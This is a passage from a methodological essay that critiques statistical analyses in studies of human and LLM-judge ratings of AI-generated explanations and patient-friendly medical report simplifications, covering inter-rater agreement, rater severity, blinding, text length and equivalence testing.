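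Alpha also depends on how it measures the distance between ratings. Krippendorff's ordinal version counts how many of the ratings lie between two categories, while the numerical version subtracts the category numbers. In one of his examples, with four observers, the ordinal version gives 0.815, the numerical version 0.849, and a version that counts only exact matches 0.743. Feustel and colleagues don't name their version, but differences this small would not change their findings.

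Among the experts, alpha was 0.556 for usefulness, 0.466 for coherence and 0.336 for plausibility, but only 0.018 for factual correctness. The correctness figure is low partly because so many ratings were at the top of the scale. The experts' correctness ratings for the templates averaged 4.54, so at least 54% of them must have been 5s. Alpha was highest for SHAP explanations, at 0.295, where the LLM's errors led to many low scores, and was negative for the other three types.

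But the laypeople's alpha for correctness was just as low, at 0.036, and their averages of 3.59 and 3.79 were well below the top of the scale. They gave different scores to the same answers. The rule about unsupported statements may be one reason, because a rater has to compare each claim with the source material and then decide how many points to deduct for an unsupported one.

### Choosing the three raters who agree most

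Feustel and colleagues calculated alpha from complete sets of ratings, using the three raters in each group who agreed most on each criterion. Selecting raters this way inflates agreement. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis, because researchers use the same data to choose a subset and to draw conclusions about it. Nine raters form 84 possible trios. If all nine rated 40 answers at random, the trio that agreed most would typically have an alpha of about 0.2.

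The effect was probably smaller here. Only three experts and four laypeople rated all 20 dialogues, so if "complete" meant all of them, Feustel and colleagues could choose only one trio of experts and had four possible trios of laypeople. Picking the best of four random trios adds less than 0.1 to alpha on average. The experts' 0.018 may therefore be an ordinary estimate from three people, while the laypeople's values are likely to be somewhat too high. Readers could judge this better if the paper also gave alpha for all the raters, which can be calculated even when some ratings are missing.

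### Significant differences without agreement

The experts hardly agreed about correctness, but their ratings could still show a clear difference between the systems. Alpha describes how well one person's score for an answer predicts another person's score for it, whereas the significance test compares two averages of about 125 ratings each.

Suppose the experts' correctness scores varied around each system's average with a standard deviation of 1.1, and the experts agreed only in scoring the templates 0.72 points higher on average. That shared preference would account for about 10% of the variance, so alpha would be about 0.1. A t-test that treated the same ratings as independent would give a t of about 5. The study could support a claim about the two systems but not about any particular answer. A developer who used one expert's ratings to find the LLM's wrong answers would mostly be picking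 up that expert's quirks.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to coherence. If the published alphas pool both systems' answers, part of the 0.466 comes from everyone rating the LLM higher, so this alpha doesn't show that the experts could tell the LLM's more coherent answers from its less coherent ones.

A larger panel had similar trouble agreeing. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, asked 16 practicing managers to rate an LLM's advice on ten business decisions, using four criteria and a 1–5 scale. The rank correlation between two managers' ratings averaged only 0.158 across all 120 pairs. Average ratings for the four criteria ranged from 4.45 to 4.66, so there was little variation on which the managers could agree.

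Averaging helps a great deal with this many raters. If r is the typical correlation between two raters, the correlation to be expected between the averages of two panels of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.158, this gives a reliability of 0.75 for panels of 16 but only 0.36 for panels of three. Two panels of 16 managers can therefore rank pieces of advice fairly consistently even though individual managers agree only weakly, provided that both panels come from the same kinds of managers.

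Ozturk Birim and colleagues tested whether an LLM could replace the managers as a judge. The LLM's scores had a correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average, while individual managers' ratings had a correlation of 0.158 with each other, so they concluded that the LLM matched the group better than any one expert matched another. This comparison gives the LLM an advantage, because an average of 16 people contains much less noise than one person's ratings. By the same reasoning as in the formula, a typical manager's ratings should have a correlation of about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The LLM's correlation is still about twice as high as that, but it is more than four times as high as 0.158.

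A correlation also ignores whether one rater scores consistently higher than another. The LLM judge's scores averaged 3.53 and the managers' averaged 4.58, and the two were within one point of each other in only 57.5% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha counts such a difference as disagreement.

### Percentage agreement

Some researchers avoid the ceiling problem by reporting how often raters gave the same score. *Frankentext* (2025), which evaluates stories that an LLM assembled from random fragments of text, reports agreement of 67% to 97%. Its chance-corrected values are low because one answer dominated the ratings. Percentages are easy to understand, but readers also need to know how often raters would agree by chance. Two people who pick at random from five categories match 20% of the time and come within one point of each other 52% of the time. If they both favor the same category, chance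 agreement is higher.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), Small, Austrian and colleagues had eight hospital physicians compare 100 pairs of summaries of patients' stays on a five-step scale, from one being much better to the other being much better. Two physicians judged each pair. Depending on the criterion, they gave the same answer for 26% to 47% of pairs and answers within one step of each other for 63% to 88%.

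On at least one criterion, chance could explain the agreement in the second range. When comparing the summaries for invented facts, the physicians saw no difference in 129 of the 200 evaluations. Two physicians answering at random, with the frequencies the study found, would have matched about 47% of the time, which equals the best exact agreement on any criterion. As a group, the physicians still found more invented facts in the LLM-drafted summaries, but the study provides no evidence that two of them would point to the same ones.

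Small and colleagues treat all 200 evaluations as independent, citing the agreement between physicians. But that agreement means the two ratings of each pair are clustered, which is a reason not to treat them as independent.

### Unpaired tests on paired ratings

Feustel and colleagues compared the systems with rank-sum tests, which are meant for unrelated groups, although each rater scored both answers in many of the dialogues. Ignoring this pairing tends to make p-values too high, while treating each rater's many scores as independent tends to make them too low. The published averages are not enough to determine which error was larger.

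The averages are enough to judge which results are robust, because on a scale from 1 to 5 the average limits how much the ratings can vary. Even if the ratings varied as much as possible and the two systems' ratings were uncorrelated, the difference in the experts' coherence ratings would be 5.2 standard errors from zero. Clustering by expert would have to reduce the effective number of ratings about sevenfold to make that difference non-significant. Since the nine experts each gave about 14 ratings per system, this would require an intraclass correlation of almost 0.5, which is unlikely. For factual correctness, the difference would be 3.6 standard errors from zero, and an intraclass correlation of about 0.19 would make it non-significant. The evidence that the experts doubted the LLM's accuracy is therefore weaker than the evidence that they liked its style, although the paper reports a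 p-value below 0.01 for both.

A mixed-effects model would have accounted for both the pairing and the clustering. Zhang (2026) used one in *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, where nine experts rated 60 answers from a specialized chatbot, a general one and standard health leaflets. The model had random intercepts for raters and questions but no random slopes, so its p-values may still be too low.

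### Comparing significance across groups

Feustel and colleagues say in their abstract that perceptions of factual correctness "vary significantly by annotator expertise". Their evidence is that the difference between the systems was significant among experts (p < 0.01) but not among laypeople (p = 0.42). These two tests can't establish that perceptions vary by expertise, because neither compares experts with laypeople.

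The blog post *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* illustrates the mistake with two experiments. One estimates a significant effect of 25 and the other a non-significant effect of 10, both with a standard error of 10. The difference between the effects is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so the two results are compatible.

In Feustel and colleagues' results for similar cases, experts scored the LLM explanations 0.40 points lower than the template ones (p = 0.013), while laypeople scored them 0.63 points higher (p = 0.13). The laypeople's difference was larger but not significant.

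This mistake is common in published research. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies that could have tested whether a treatment affected males and females differently, and found that only 29% of the analyses included that test. Most of the others compared the p-values for each sex.

The experts rated the LLM explanations 0.72 points below the template ones, while the laypeople rated them 0.20 points above, so the difference between LLM and template ratings changes by 0.92 points from one group to the other. With the largest variation that the averages allow, and all ratings treated as independent, the standard error of that change would be 0.30 and p would be about 0.002. More realistic variation would lower the p-value, but clustering in the ratings would raise it. The groups probably did differ, although the published tests don't show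 it. A proper analysis would add the rater's group to a mixed-effects model and estimate how much the difference between LLM and template ratings depends on the group.

Experts and laypeople gave the LLM almost the same average correctness score, 3.82 and 3.79, but experts scored the templates 4.54 and laypeople scored them 3.59. These averages suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about the templates, whereas Feustel and colleagues tentatively conclude that experts judged the LLM's accuracy more critically than laypeople did. Experts scored the LLM much lower than laypeople did only on the SHAP answers, where laypeople also scored it below the template. Perhaps laypeople gave lower correctness scores to templates they found hard to follow, while experts could see that the stilted text was correct.

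### Separating severity from quality

Another possible explanation is that the laypeople were simply harsher raters. Psychologists and education researchers have long dealt with this problem in exams, where a candidate's mark depends partly on which examiner reads the answer. Many of them use Rasch models, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) apply the "many-facet" version to ratings of online comments in *Rating the Raters*. In their model, the probability of a rating of k rather than k − 1 depends on four quantities:

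log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − τₖ

Each text has a quality, each criterion a difficulty and each rater a severity, and τₖ is the threshold for step k of the rating scale. The model estimates all four from the ratings and puts them on a common scale. It is closely related to ordinal regression with a term for each rater.

An invented example shows what severity does. Let the thresholds be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the difficulty 0. Two explanations have qualities of 1 and 2. A lenient rater has a severity of −1 and a strict one a severity of 1. The model then predicts these average ratings:

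| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with quality 1 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Explanation with quality 2 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

If the lenient rater scores only the first explanation and the strict rater only the second, the worse explanation scores higher, 4.5 to 3.9. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, warn that this can happen in rankings where LLMs act as judges, and that collecting more ratings in the same way makes the wrong result more precise without correcting it.

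When each rater scores both explanations, both raters give the better one a higher score. But the lenient rater's scores differ by 0.3 points and the strict rater's by 0.9, because the lenient rater is already close to the top of the scale. Two groups can therefore report gaps of different sizes even if they see the same difference in quality. Severity can't reverse the order in this model, because it lowers the scores of both explanations. It therefore can't be the reason if the laypeople really did find the LLM's counterfactuals more accurate than the templates while the experts found them less accurate.

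A Rasch model needs raters who have rated some of the same items. If one group of experts had rated only SHAP answers and another only counterfactuals, nobody could separate strict experts from bad answers. In Feustel and colleagues' study, three experts rated all 20 dialogues, which links the other experts' ratings. A simpler check on the low SHAP scores is that the experts who gave the LLM's SHAP answers an average of 2.35 gave the templates 4.55, so they were not strict in general.

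The model assumes that a rater is equally strict with every text. It would need an additional term, much like a random slope, for an expert who is generous to templates and harsh to LLMs. Users of Rasch models also check whether the steps of the scale work as intended. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine LLMs rate comments on several five-step questions, including whether a comment called for violence. The LLMs agreed well on that question, with an alpha of 0.758, but the scale did not really have five steps. Its thresholds were out of order, which means that some steps were never the most likely answer for any comment.

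## Two expert raters disagree about the same 64 medical reports

The two experts recruited by Reimann, Haug and colleagues (2026) for *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting* differed in strictness and tended to prefer different texts. These are separate disagreements, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same explanation. The study used 64 reports from a German clinic that treats older people at risk of falling. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, rewrote each report in plain language, using a prompt with four worked examples. Two physicians rewrote the same reports for comparison, 32 each.

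A sports scientist with four years in geriatric care and a geriatrician with 15 years of experience then rated all 128 texts without knowing who had written them. So did 64 people aged 65 to 91 with no medical training, who stood in for patients. Each rater scored four criteria, and Reimann and colleagues added the scores up to a total between 4 and 20:

| Rater | Physicians' texts | AI texts | Difference | 95% interval | p |
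|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports scientist | 16.77 | 17.89 | +1.13 | 0.50 to 1.75 | 0.001 |
| Geriatrician | 14.52 | 13.92 | −0.59 | −1.40 to 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Patient representatives | 14.95 | 17.27 | +2.31 | 1.10 to 3.52 | <0.001 |

The intervals follow from the published effect sizes, which divide each mean difference by the standard deviation of the paired differences.

One expert saw a clear improvement and the other, if anything, a decline. Their preferences differ by 1.72 points, with p at most about 0.02 however their ratings of individual reports were correlated. The two experts' differences average to +0.27, less than 2% of the 16-point range. Reporting only this average would suggest that the experts saw almost no difference between the texts.

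Reimann and colleagues report each expert's ratings separately, so readers can see the disagreement. But in their conclusion they describe "a tendency toward the AI-generated simplifications" in the expert ratings, which fits the experts' average better than the geriatrician's ratings.

### What 64 reports say about two people

With 64 reports, the study estimates the sports scientist's average preference to within about 0.6 points and the geriatrician's to within 0.8. These margins apply to the same two people rating other reports from the same clinic. For experts in general, the study has only two observations, the raters' averages of +1.13 and −0.59. They give a 95% confidence interval of about −10.7 to 11.2 for the average preference among experts, where the largest possible difference is 16.

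More reports would hardly help. With 128 instead of 64, the interval would extend about 10.7 points to each side of the average instead of 10.9. More experts would help a great deal, assuming their average preferences vary as much as those of these two, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points:

| Experts, each rating all 64 reports | Interval extends to each side by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
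| 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.6 |

The 1.2 is only a rough guess because it comes from two people. Still, the table suggests that it would have been better to spread the same number of ratings across more experts. If 16 experts had each rated eight of the reports, the interval would have extended about 0.8 points to each side. Pandita and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations with chatbot conversations. On one measure of error, the best use of 1,000 ratings was 40 raters for each of 25 conversations when the researchers ignored who gave which rating, and 100 raters for each of 10 conversations when they took it into account.

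Radiologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because a new kind of scan may help some doctors more than others. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) explains that the doctors who read the scans can be treated as "fixed" or "random". If they are fixed, the conclusions apply to new patients, but only when the same doctors read the scans. Treating them as random extends the conclusions to similar doctors, but requires more data. In the paper's example, which compares two kinds of MRI for detecting a torn aorta, a study with five readers needs 126 patients if the readers are fixed and 213 if they are random, while with three random readers even 2,000 patients are not enough.

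Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. With fewer, they advise researchers to limit their conclusions to the readers they studied. Even with five readers, the results can depend on whether the analysis applies only to those readers (treating them as fixed) or to readers in general (treating them as random). In *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, two advantages of a new method at the full radiation dose were significant when the five readers were treated as fixed, but not when they were treated as random.

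Research on simplified medical reports normally uses small panels of raters. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) covers 38 studies, with a median of three clinicians per study. Pooling the studies gives a better idea of what clinicians think than any single study does, although the clinicians rated different reports from different models.

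The patient representatives' ratings are much better evidence about people like them. Each person rated only once, apparently on the two versions of one report, so the 64 differences come from 64 people and are not clustered by rater. The interval from 1.10 to 3.52 therefore accounts for variation in both taste and reports. It applies to older people from the Ulm area who read about someone else's health, and patients may react differently to their own reports.

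The comparison texts have the same weakness as the expert ratings, because only two physicians wrote them. Patient representatives rated one physician's texts significantly higher than the other's, but the physicians worked on different reports, so we can't tell whether one wrote better or had easier cases. The study shows that patients preferred Gemma's texts to these two physicians' texts, but it is weaker evidence that they would prefer Gemma's texts to most physicians' texts.

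### Who counts as an expert

Reimann and colleagues call both raters medical experts, but one is a sports scientist and the other is a geriatrician. Their disagreement might reflect their professions or just their personal tastes, and the study can't separate the two with only one rater from each profession. Doing so would take several sports scientists and several geriatricians.

In the radiology studies, the raters' profession made little difference on average. Alabed and colleagues report mean accuracy ratings of 4.51 from radiologists and 4.41 from other clinicians (p = 0.62). The published intervals are compatible with radiologists' mean rating being up to half a point higher or 0.3 points lower than other clinicians'. The two groups mostly worked in different studies.

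Experts also differ in whether they know only the field or the exact question. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues hired five scientists to judge AI-written research reports. In one part of the study, the scientists judged answers to questions in or near their field. In another, they wrote questions about topics they knew very well and judged the answers to those. An LLM judge agreed with their overall preferences in 65% of comparisons in the first part and 57% in the second. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that LLMs judge more like near-experts than like deep experts, but with only 60 comparisons in the first part and 75 in the second, the eight-point gap could easily be chance.

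Their results on individual experts are more relevant to the medical reports. One expert's overall preferences followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Two experts can thus rate texts identically on every criterion and still prefer different ones. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, argue that such disagreement can reflect real differences in professional judgment rather than noise. They tried to make an eight-billion-parameter language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. Adding an expert's own description of their criteria made the model's predictions worse for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts may not be able to put their standards into words, but a model this small may also be bad at applying written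 standards.

Hwang and colleagues advise choosing raters to match the purpose of the evaluation. For the medical reports, that means using different raters for different criteria. A geriatrician is probably the better judge of whether a text omits an important treatment, and older people without medical training are better judges of whether they can follow it. Averaging the sports scientist's and the geriatrician's ratings gives both raters equal weight on every criterion, even where one of them knows more.

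### Four criteria in one total

The experts agreed more about the individual criteria than their totals suggest. The table gives rank-biserial correlations, which summarize the signed-rank test. A value of +1 means that every non-zero difference favored the AI text, and −1 means that every non-zero difference favored the physician's text.

| Criterion | Sports scientist | p | Geriatrician | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
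| Clarity | +0.90 | <0.001 | +0.33 | 0.06 |
| Appropriate language | +0.82 | <0.001 | +0.33 | 0.08 |
| Correctness | +0.44 | 0.01 | −0.22 | 0.21 |
| Completeness | −0.53 | 0.001 | −0.71 | <0.001 |

Both experts rated the physicians' texts as more complete and leaned towards the AI texts on clarity and language. They leaned in opposite directions only on correctness, where the geriatrician's ratings show no clear difference. Much of the disagreement in their total scores may come from how large a difference each expert saw on each criterion.

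The total therefore depends on which criteria enter it and how much each one counts. Reimann and colleagues give medians for the criteria but not means, so readers can't recalculate it. An invented set of mean differences that adds up to the published totals shows what could happen. Suppose the sports scientist's differences were +0.70 for clarity, +0.60 for language, +0.25 for correctness and −0.42 for completeness, and the geriatrician's were +0.20, +0.15, −0.15 and −0.79. Different ways of combining them give these results:

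| Criteria in the total | Sports scientist | Geriatrician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, equally weighted | +1.13 | −0.59 | +0.27 |
| All except completeness | +1.55 | +0.20 | +0.88 |
| All four, completeness counted twice | +0.71 | −1.38 | −0.34 |
| Only correctness and completeness | −0.17 | −0.94 | −0.56 |

In these ratings, both experts score the AI texts higher if completeness is left out, but score the physicians' texts higher if only correctness and completeness count. Even a simple sum of the four scores in effect gives readability half the weight, because clarity and appropriate language are closely related. Researchers who need a single number should choose the weights before they see the ratings and explain their choice. Otherwise, they can report the criteria separately.

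The patient representatives' totals also run from 4 to 20 but measure something else. The representatives rated clarity, language, and whether the content was appropriate and positive, and they preferred the AI texts on all four. They did not rate correctness or completeness, which they could hardly have judged, so their total lacks the criterion on which both experts preferred the physicians' texts. An omission could also raise their total, because a text that leaves out a worrying recommendation may sound more positive.

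Reimann and colleagues checked how serious the omissions were. At least one expert had rated the AI text as less complete in 48 of the 64 cases. In three of these, the AI text had left out information that directly affected treatment (one recommendation for an MRI scan and two referrals to hospital). These three cases make up about 5% of all 64 reports, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 13%. The reviewers were not independent. One was the sports scientist and the other was a physician who had written half of the comparison texts. When they disagreed, the developer of the AI tool joined the discussion.

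A newer Gemma model did not repeat the three omissions in an informal test. But missing a hospital referral harms a patient more than a few clearer sentences can help, and in a total score, a one-point drop in completeness counts the same whether the missing item was a referral or a routine check-up.

### Length

The physicians' texts averaged 2,510 characters and the AI texts 1,523. Longer texts got higher completeness ratings, with rank correlations of 0.29 for the sports scientist and 0.25 for the geriatrician. Perhaps the physicians' texts seemed more complete because they were longer, and an AI text of the same length would have scored as high.

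The correlations can't settle this because they pool the AI's and the physicians' texts. If the physicians' texts are longer and also more complete for some other reason, length and completeness will be correlated even if length has no effect. Reimann and colleagues therefore fitted regressions with authorship, length and their interaction, so that the effect of length could differ between AI and physicians. None of these terms was significant. They concluded that the difference in completeness reflects a trade-off with conciseness in which neither humans nor AI have an advantage.

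For the sports scientist, the odds of a higher completeness rating for an AI text were 0.166 times those for a physician's text, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 18.5. For the geriatrician, the interval for the same odds ratio runs from 0.009 to 64.7. These intervals are so wide that the results are compatible with AI authorship making a text seem much less complete, much more complete or neither.

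One reason is that the AI texts barely vary in length. Their standard deviation is 163 characters, against 1,079 for the physicians', so they contain little information about how longer AI texts would do. Another is the way the model is set up. When a regression includes an interaction with length, the authorship coefficient is the difference between AI and physicians at a length of zero, unless the researchers first subtract a typical length. The regression of the patient representatives' totals shows that they did not. It has an authorship coefficient of 5.178, a length coefficient of −0.041 per 100 characters and an interaction of −0.215. With lengths measured from zero, the predicted difference at each group's average length is

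5.178 − 0.041 × (15.23 − 25.10) − 0.215 × 15.23 = 2.31

which is the observed difference. The 5.178, with its interval from −3.9 to 14.3, is therefore the predicted advantage of an AI text with no characters over a physician's text with no characters.

At 1,523 characters, the average for the AI texts, the same model predicts an advantage of 1.9 points. Only the remaining 0.4 of the 2.31 points comes from the AI texts being shorter, although the interval for the length coefficient is consistent with anything from zero to about 1.3 points. The patients were therefore probably not just preferring short texts, but authorship had no significant effect in the regression. If the completeness regressions were set up the same way, the odds at 1,523 characters are about 0.40 for the sports scientist and 0.33 for the geriatrician. That suggests the AI texts seemed less complete even at equal length,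 but the published figures aren't enough to calculate a confidence interval for either estimate.

Even a well-designed regression would have trouble isolating the effect of length, because physicians may write more about complicated cases and one of the two physicians may be wordier. Researchers could instead ask the physicians for about 1,500 characters, or the model for 2,500. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes a similar experiment. In its original comparisons, the better of two AI-written texts was almost always the longer one, so the researchers generated new versions in which the worse text was longer and asked the same people to judge again. They caution that this still doesn't isolate length, because a longer text may contain more useful analysis and rewriting may change its quality in other ways.

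Longer explanations often get higher ratings in other studies too. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026), 216 people rated explanations of film recommendations, 20 from each of five prompts. The rank correlation between word count and ratings was 0.458. But one prompt produced explanations of about one sentence, much shorter than the others, and these got the lowest ratings. If those 20 had been the shortest and the lowest-rated of the 100, the correlation would have been 0.48 even with no relationship among the other 80. The correlation may therefore be due more to that prompt than to length.

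The short explanations were also more truthful, because they described the actual connection the recommender had found between films. The highest-rated prompt described the user only as an occasional film watcher who did not know how recommenders work. It left out the user's viewing history and the connection the recommender had found, so the model had to make up the reasons. A longer explanation can therefore get a better rating even when its content is invented. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that people do not reliably notice when an explanation is not factual.

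A better check is to look at length within each system. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* did this for answers about hip replacement. After adjusting for model, doubling the word count was associated with about 27 times the odds of a higher comprehensiveness rating. Longer answers may have covered more or only looked thorough, and we can't tell which from the ratings. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, length was associated with higher satisfaction for clinicians' replies, which averaged 254 characters, but not clearly for AI replies, which averaged 1,471. Extra length may matter less once a reply is long enough. The older people in Reimann and colleagues' study preferred the shorter texts.

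### An equivalence test on text similarity

Reimann and colleagues also tested for equivalence, but on a computed measure of how similar each text was to the original report. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two lists is close to 1 when the texts have similar content. The physicians' texts averaged 0.767 and the AI texts 0.749. The equivalence margin was the average difference between the two physicians, about 0.03 according to the published figures. The test gave p = 0.02, so the AI texts were equivalent to the physicians' within that margin.

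The AI texts were also significantly less similar to the originals. The effect size of 0.379 implies p ≈ 0.004 in an ordinary paired t-test. This is compatible with passing the test, but the margin is hard to defend. It measures how much two physicians differed on different sets of reports, so it depends on their writing styles and the difficulty of their cases. Less consistent physicians would have made the test easier to pass. The margin is also imprecise, because the confidence interval for the difference between the physicians runs from about a third of the estimate to almost twice the estimate. With a margin at the lower end, about 0.01, the AI texts would have failed.

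The abstract of the preprint, *Large Language Models Produce Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports via Few-Shot Prompting*, used the term "statistical equivalence" and described the goal as "expert quality". The published abstract uses the more cautious word "comparable", but a reader who sees it next to p = 0.02 could still mistake the result for a finding about quality. As Reimann and colleagues acknowledge, high similarity does not guarantee that a text is complete or safe. Leaving out one sentence about a hospital referral may barely change the similarity score.

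The researchers did not test whether the ratings of the two kinds of text were equivalent, and the geriatrician's p-value of 0.15 does not show that they were. With a margin of one point on the 4–20 scale, neither expert's ratings would have shown equivalence. The geriatrician's 90% confidence interval for the difference, from −1.26 to 0.08 points, extends past the margin in the physicians' favor, and the sports scientist's, from 0.60 to 1.65, extends past it in the AI's favor.

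## Physicians rate answers with and without knowing the source

The raters of the medical reports did not know who had written each one. Researchers blind raters in this way so that opinions of AI, or hopes for a new system, do not affect the scores. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials* (2013) pooled clinical trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had used the same subjective scales. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment by 68% (95% confidence interval 14% to 230%).

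Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, found no such difference when physicians rated LLM answers. Five physicians from different specialties at an Israeli hospital took part in two stages. In the first, each put five dilemmas about real patients to three LLMs: GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a system built for medicine. They could ask each model up to ten questions per dilemma and then rated its final answer. In the second stage, each physician sent the research team five new dilemmas and received four answers to each, three from the same LLMs and one from a researcher who had searched the literature by hand. The physicians knew that a human had written one of the answers, but not which one.

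The physicians rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight statements, for example that the information was clear. The median overall score for the LLM answers was 4.0 in both stages (p = 0.90).

### What else changed between the stages

This result doesn't isolate the effect of blinding, because the stages also differed in the dilemmas, the people who questioned the models and the format of the answers. (The dilemmas differed according to the methods and limitations sections, but two figure captions describe them as the same.) The physicians read unedited answers in the first stage, while in the second the researchers gave all answers a similar layout, length and style.

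The content of the answers also changed between the stages. The 75 LLM answers in the first stage cited 253 sources and the 75 in the second cited 1,091, or about 3 and 15 per answer. A researcher who checked the sources judged 99% of them relevant in the first stage and 86% in the second. If knowing an answer's source lowered ratings by 0.3 points, but physicians got answers that were 0.3 points better by asking their own questions, the two effects would cancel out.

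The blinded stage also always came second, after each physician had rated 15 LLM answers, and it showed the LLM answers next to a human one.

A p-value of 0.90 would be weak evidence of equality even without these differences. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that they could detect a difference of about 0.5 points, assuming a standard deviation of 1, but this ignores clustering by physician. With the physician as the unit of analysis, a two-sided sign test could not have given a p-value below 0.0625. The overall score is also insensitive because it is apparently the median of the eight ratings. An answer with 4s on five statements and 1s on the other three would score 4.

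### Changing only the label

To isolate the effect of blinding, researchers would collect LLM and human answers to one set of dilemmas, edit them into one format and vary only whether raters see the author. For each physician and dilemma, a computer would decide at random whether to show the authors' names. Every text would then get ratings both with and without its label, from different physicians. The effect of blinding on the comparison between LLM and human answers would be

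(LLM − human, authors shown) − (LLM − human, authors hidden)

Ben Shitrit and colleagues had expected physicians to prefer answers they obtained themselves. Testing this would take a different experiment. One physician could question the model about a dilemma and rate its final answer, and a colleague who took no part could rate the same answer.

False labels can separate what raters believe about the author from what the text contains. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used them with 65 patient questions from an online forum. Each of 1,454 laypeople read one answer, by either a physician or ChatGPT, with a label that named one or the other at random. These are the average ratings of quality on a 1–5 scale:

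| Real author | Label: chatbot | Label: physician |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.94 | 4.19 |
| Physician | 3.10 | 3.22 |

With correct labels, the chatbot leads by 3.94 − 3.22 = 0.72 points. With the same label on both answers, it leads by 0.84 or 0.97, depending on the label. An unblinded study would therefore have correctly put the chatbot ahead but understated its lead.

The size of the label effect is uncertain because Ruben and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a check, including people who misremembered the label. That left 978 people with the physician label and only 476 with the chatbot label. If the original groups were of similar size, the checks removed many more people from the chatbot group, and the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

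Labels may affect some criteria more than others. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an AI label lowered ratings of reliability and empathy but not of comprehensibility. Blinding may matter even more for LLM judges than for people. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), labels shifted choices between literary passages towards the one labelled as human by 14 percentage points among people and 34 among AI models.

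Evidence on whether an AI label lowers experts' ratings is mixed. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) showed 265 physicians advice on chest X-rays. Human experts had written all of it, but half of the physicians believed that it came from an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points higher with the human label (p = 0.001), and other physicians rated it 0.22 points higher (p = 0.165). The paper concludes that only the radiologists showed an aversion to AI. But the two effects differ by 0.31 with a standard error of 0.22, so the groups may have reacted alike. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with 222 physicians, found almost no effect. On a 1–7 scale, the AI label changed radiologists' ratings by +0.02 points and other physicians' by −0.04, but the abstract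 says that physicians rated AI advice higher.

### When blinded raters guess

Raters still form a view about the author when the label is hidden. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who weren't told the source of ten poems rated those they thought were human work 0.89 points higher than those they thought were AI work. Telling other participants that the author was a human rather than an AI raised their ratings by 0.81 points. The guesses may partly result from the ratings, because someone who likes a poem may conclude that a person wrote it.

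Such guesses bias a comparison only if raters guess differently about the two systems. Participants thought 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human poems were written by humans. Even if all 0.89 points came from their beliefs, the AI poems would gain only (0.61 − 0.55) × 0.89, or about 0.05 points. Researchers can make the same check by asking raters to guess the source after they finish rating.

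*AI in the Hot Seat* describes stricter blinding. The researchers told 30 evaluators that they were comparing twelve doctors in training, but seven of the twelve were LLMs. A cardiologist had also removed disclaimers and conversational filler from the LLM answers. Such editing makes it harder to guess the source, but it can remove part of what the study is supposed to measure. Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave all the answers a similar style, so the clarity ratings partly measured their editing.

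### Expectations before and after

Raters also judge an explanation against what they expected. *Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024) asked 15 AI experts how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explains why it classified a text as abusive. The experts then judged sample explanations from four LLMs and answered again. On average, their usefulness ratings fell by 47.78% and their trustworthiness ratings by 64.32%.

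The experts were clearly disappointed, but the percentages don't measure how disappointed they were. The first question asked them to compare a classification that had an explanation with one that didn't, while the second asked for no comparison. No control group answered both questions without seeing the explanations. The percentage also depends on how researchers number an ordinal scale. A drop from 4.5 to 2.35 on a 1–5 scale is 48%, but if the same categories are numbered 0 to 4, the drop is from 3.5 to 1.35, or 61%.

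The samples may also have made LLM explanations in general look worse than they are. All four models were small and are now old. The best known was the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The experts even rejected 39% of the reference explanations, which came from existing datasets, not the LLMs.

Expectations could have affected the physicians' ratings in the same way. One of the eight statements they rated was that the answer met expectations, and a physician who was disappointed in the first stage might expect less in the second. If half of the physicians had started with the blinded stage, such changes would have affected both conditions.

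### Eight statements and the Holm correction

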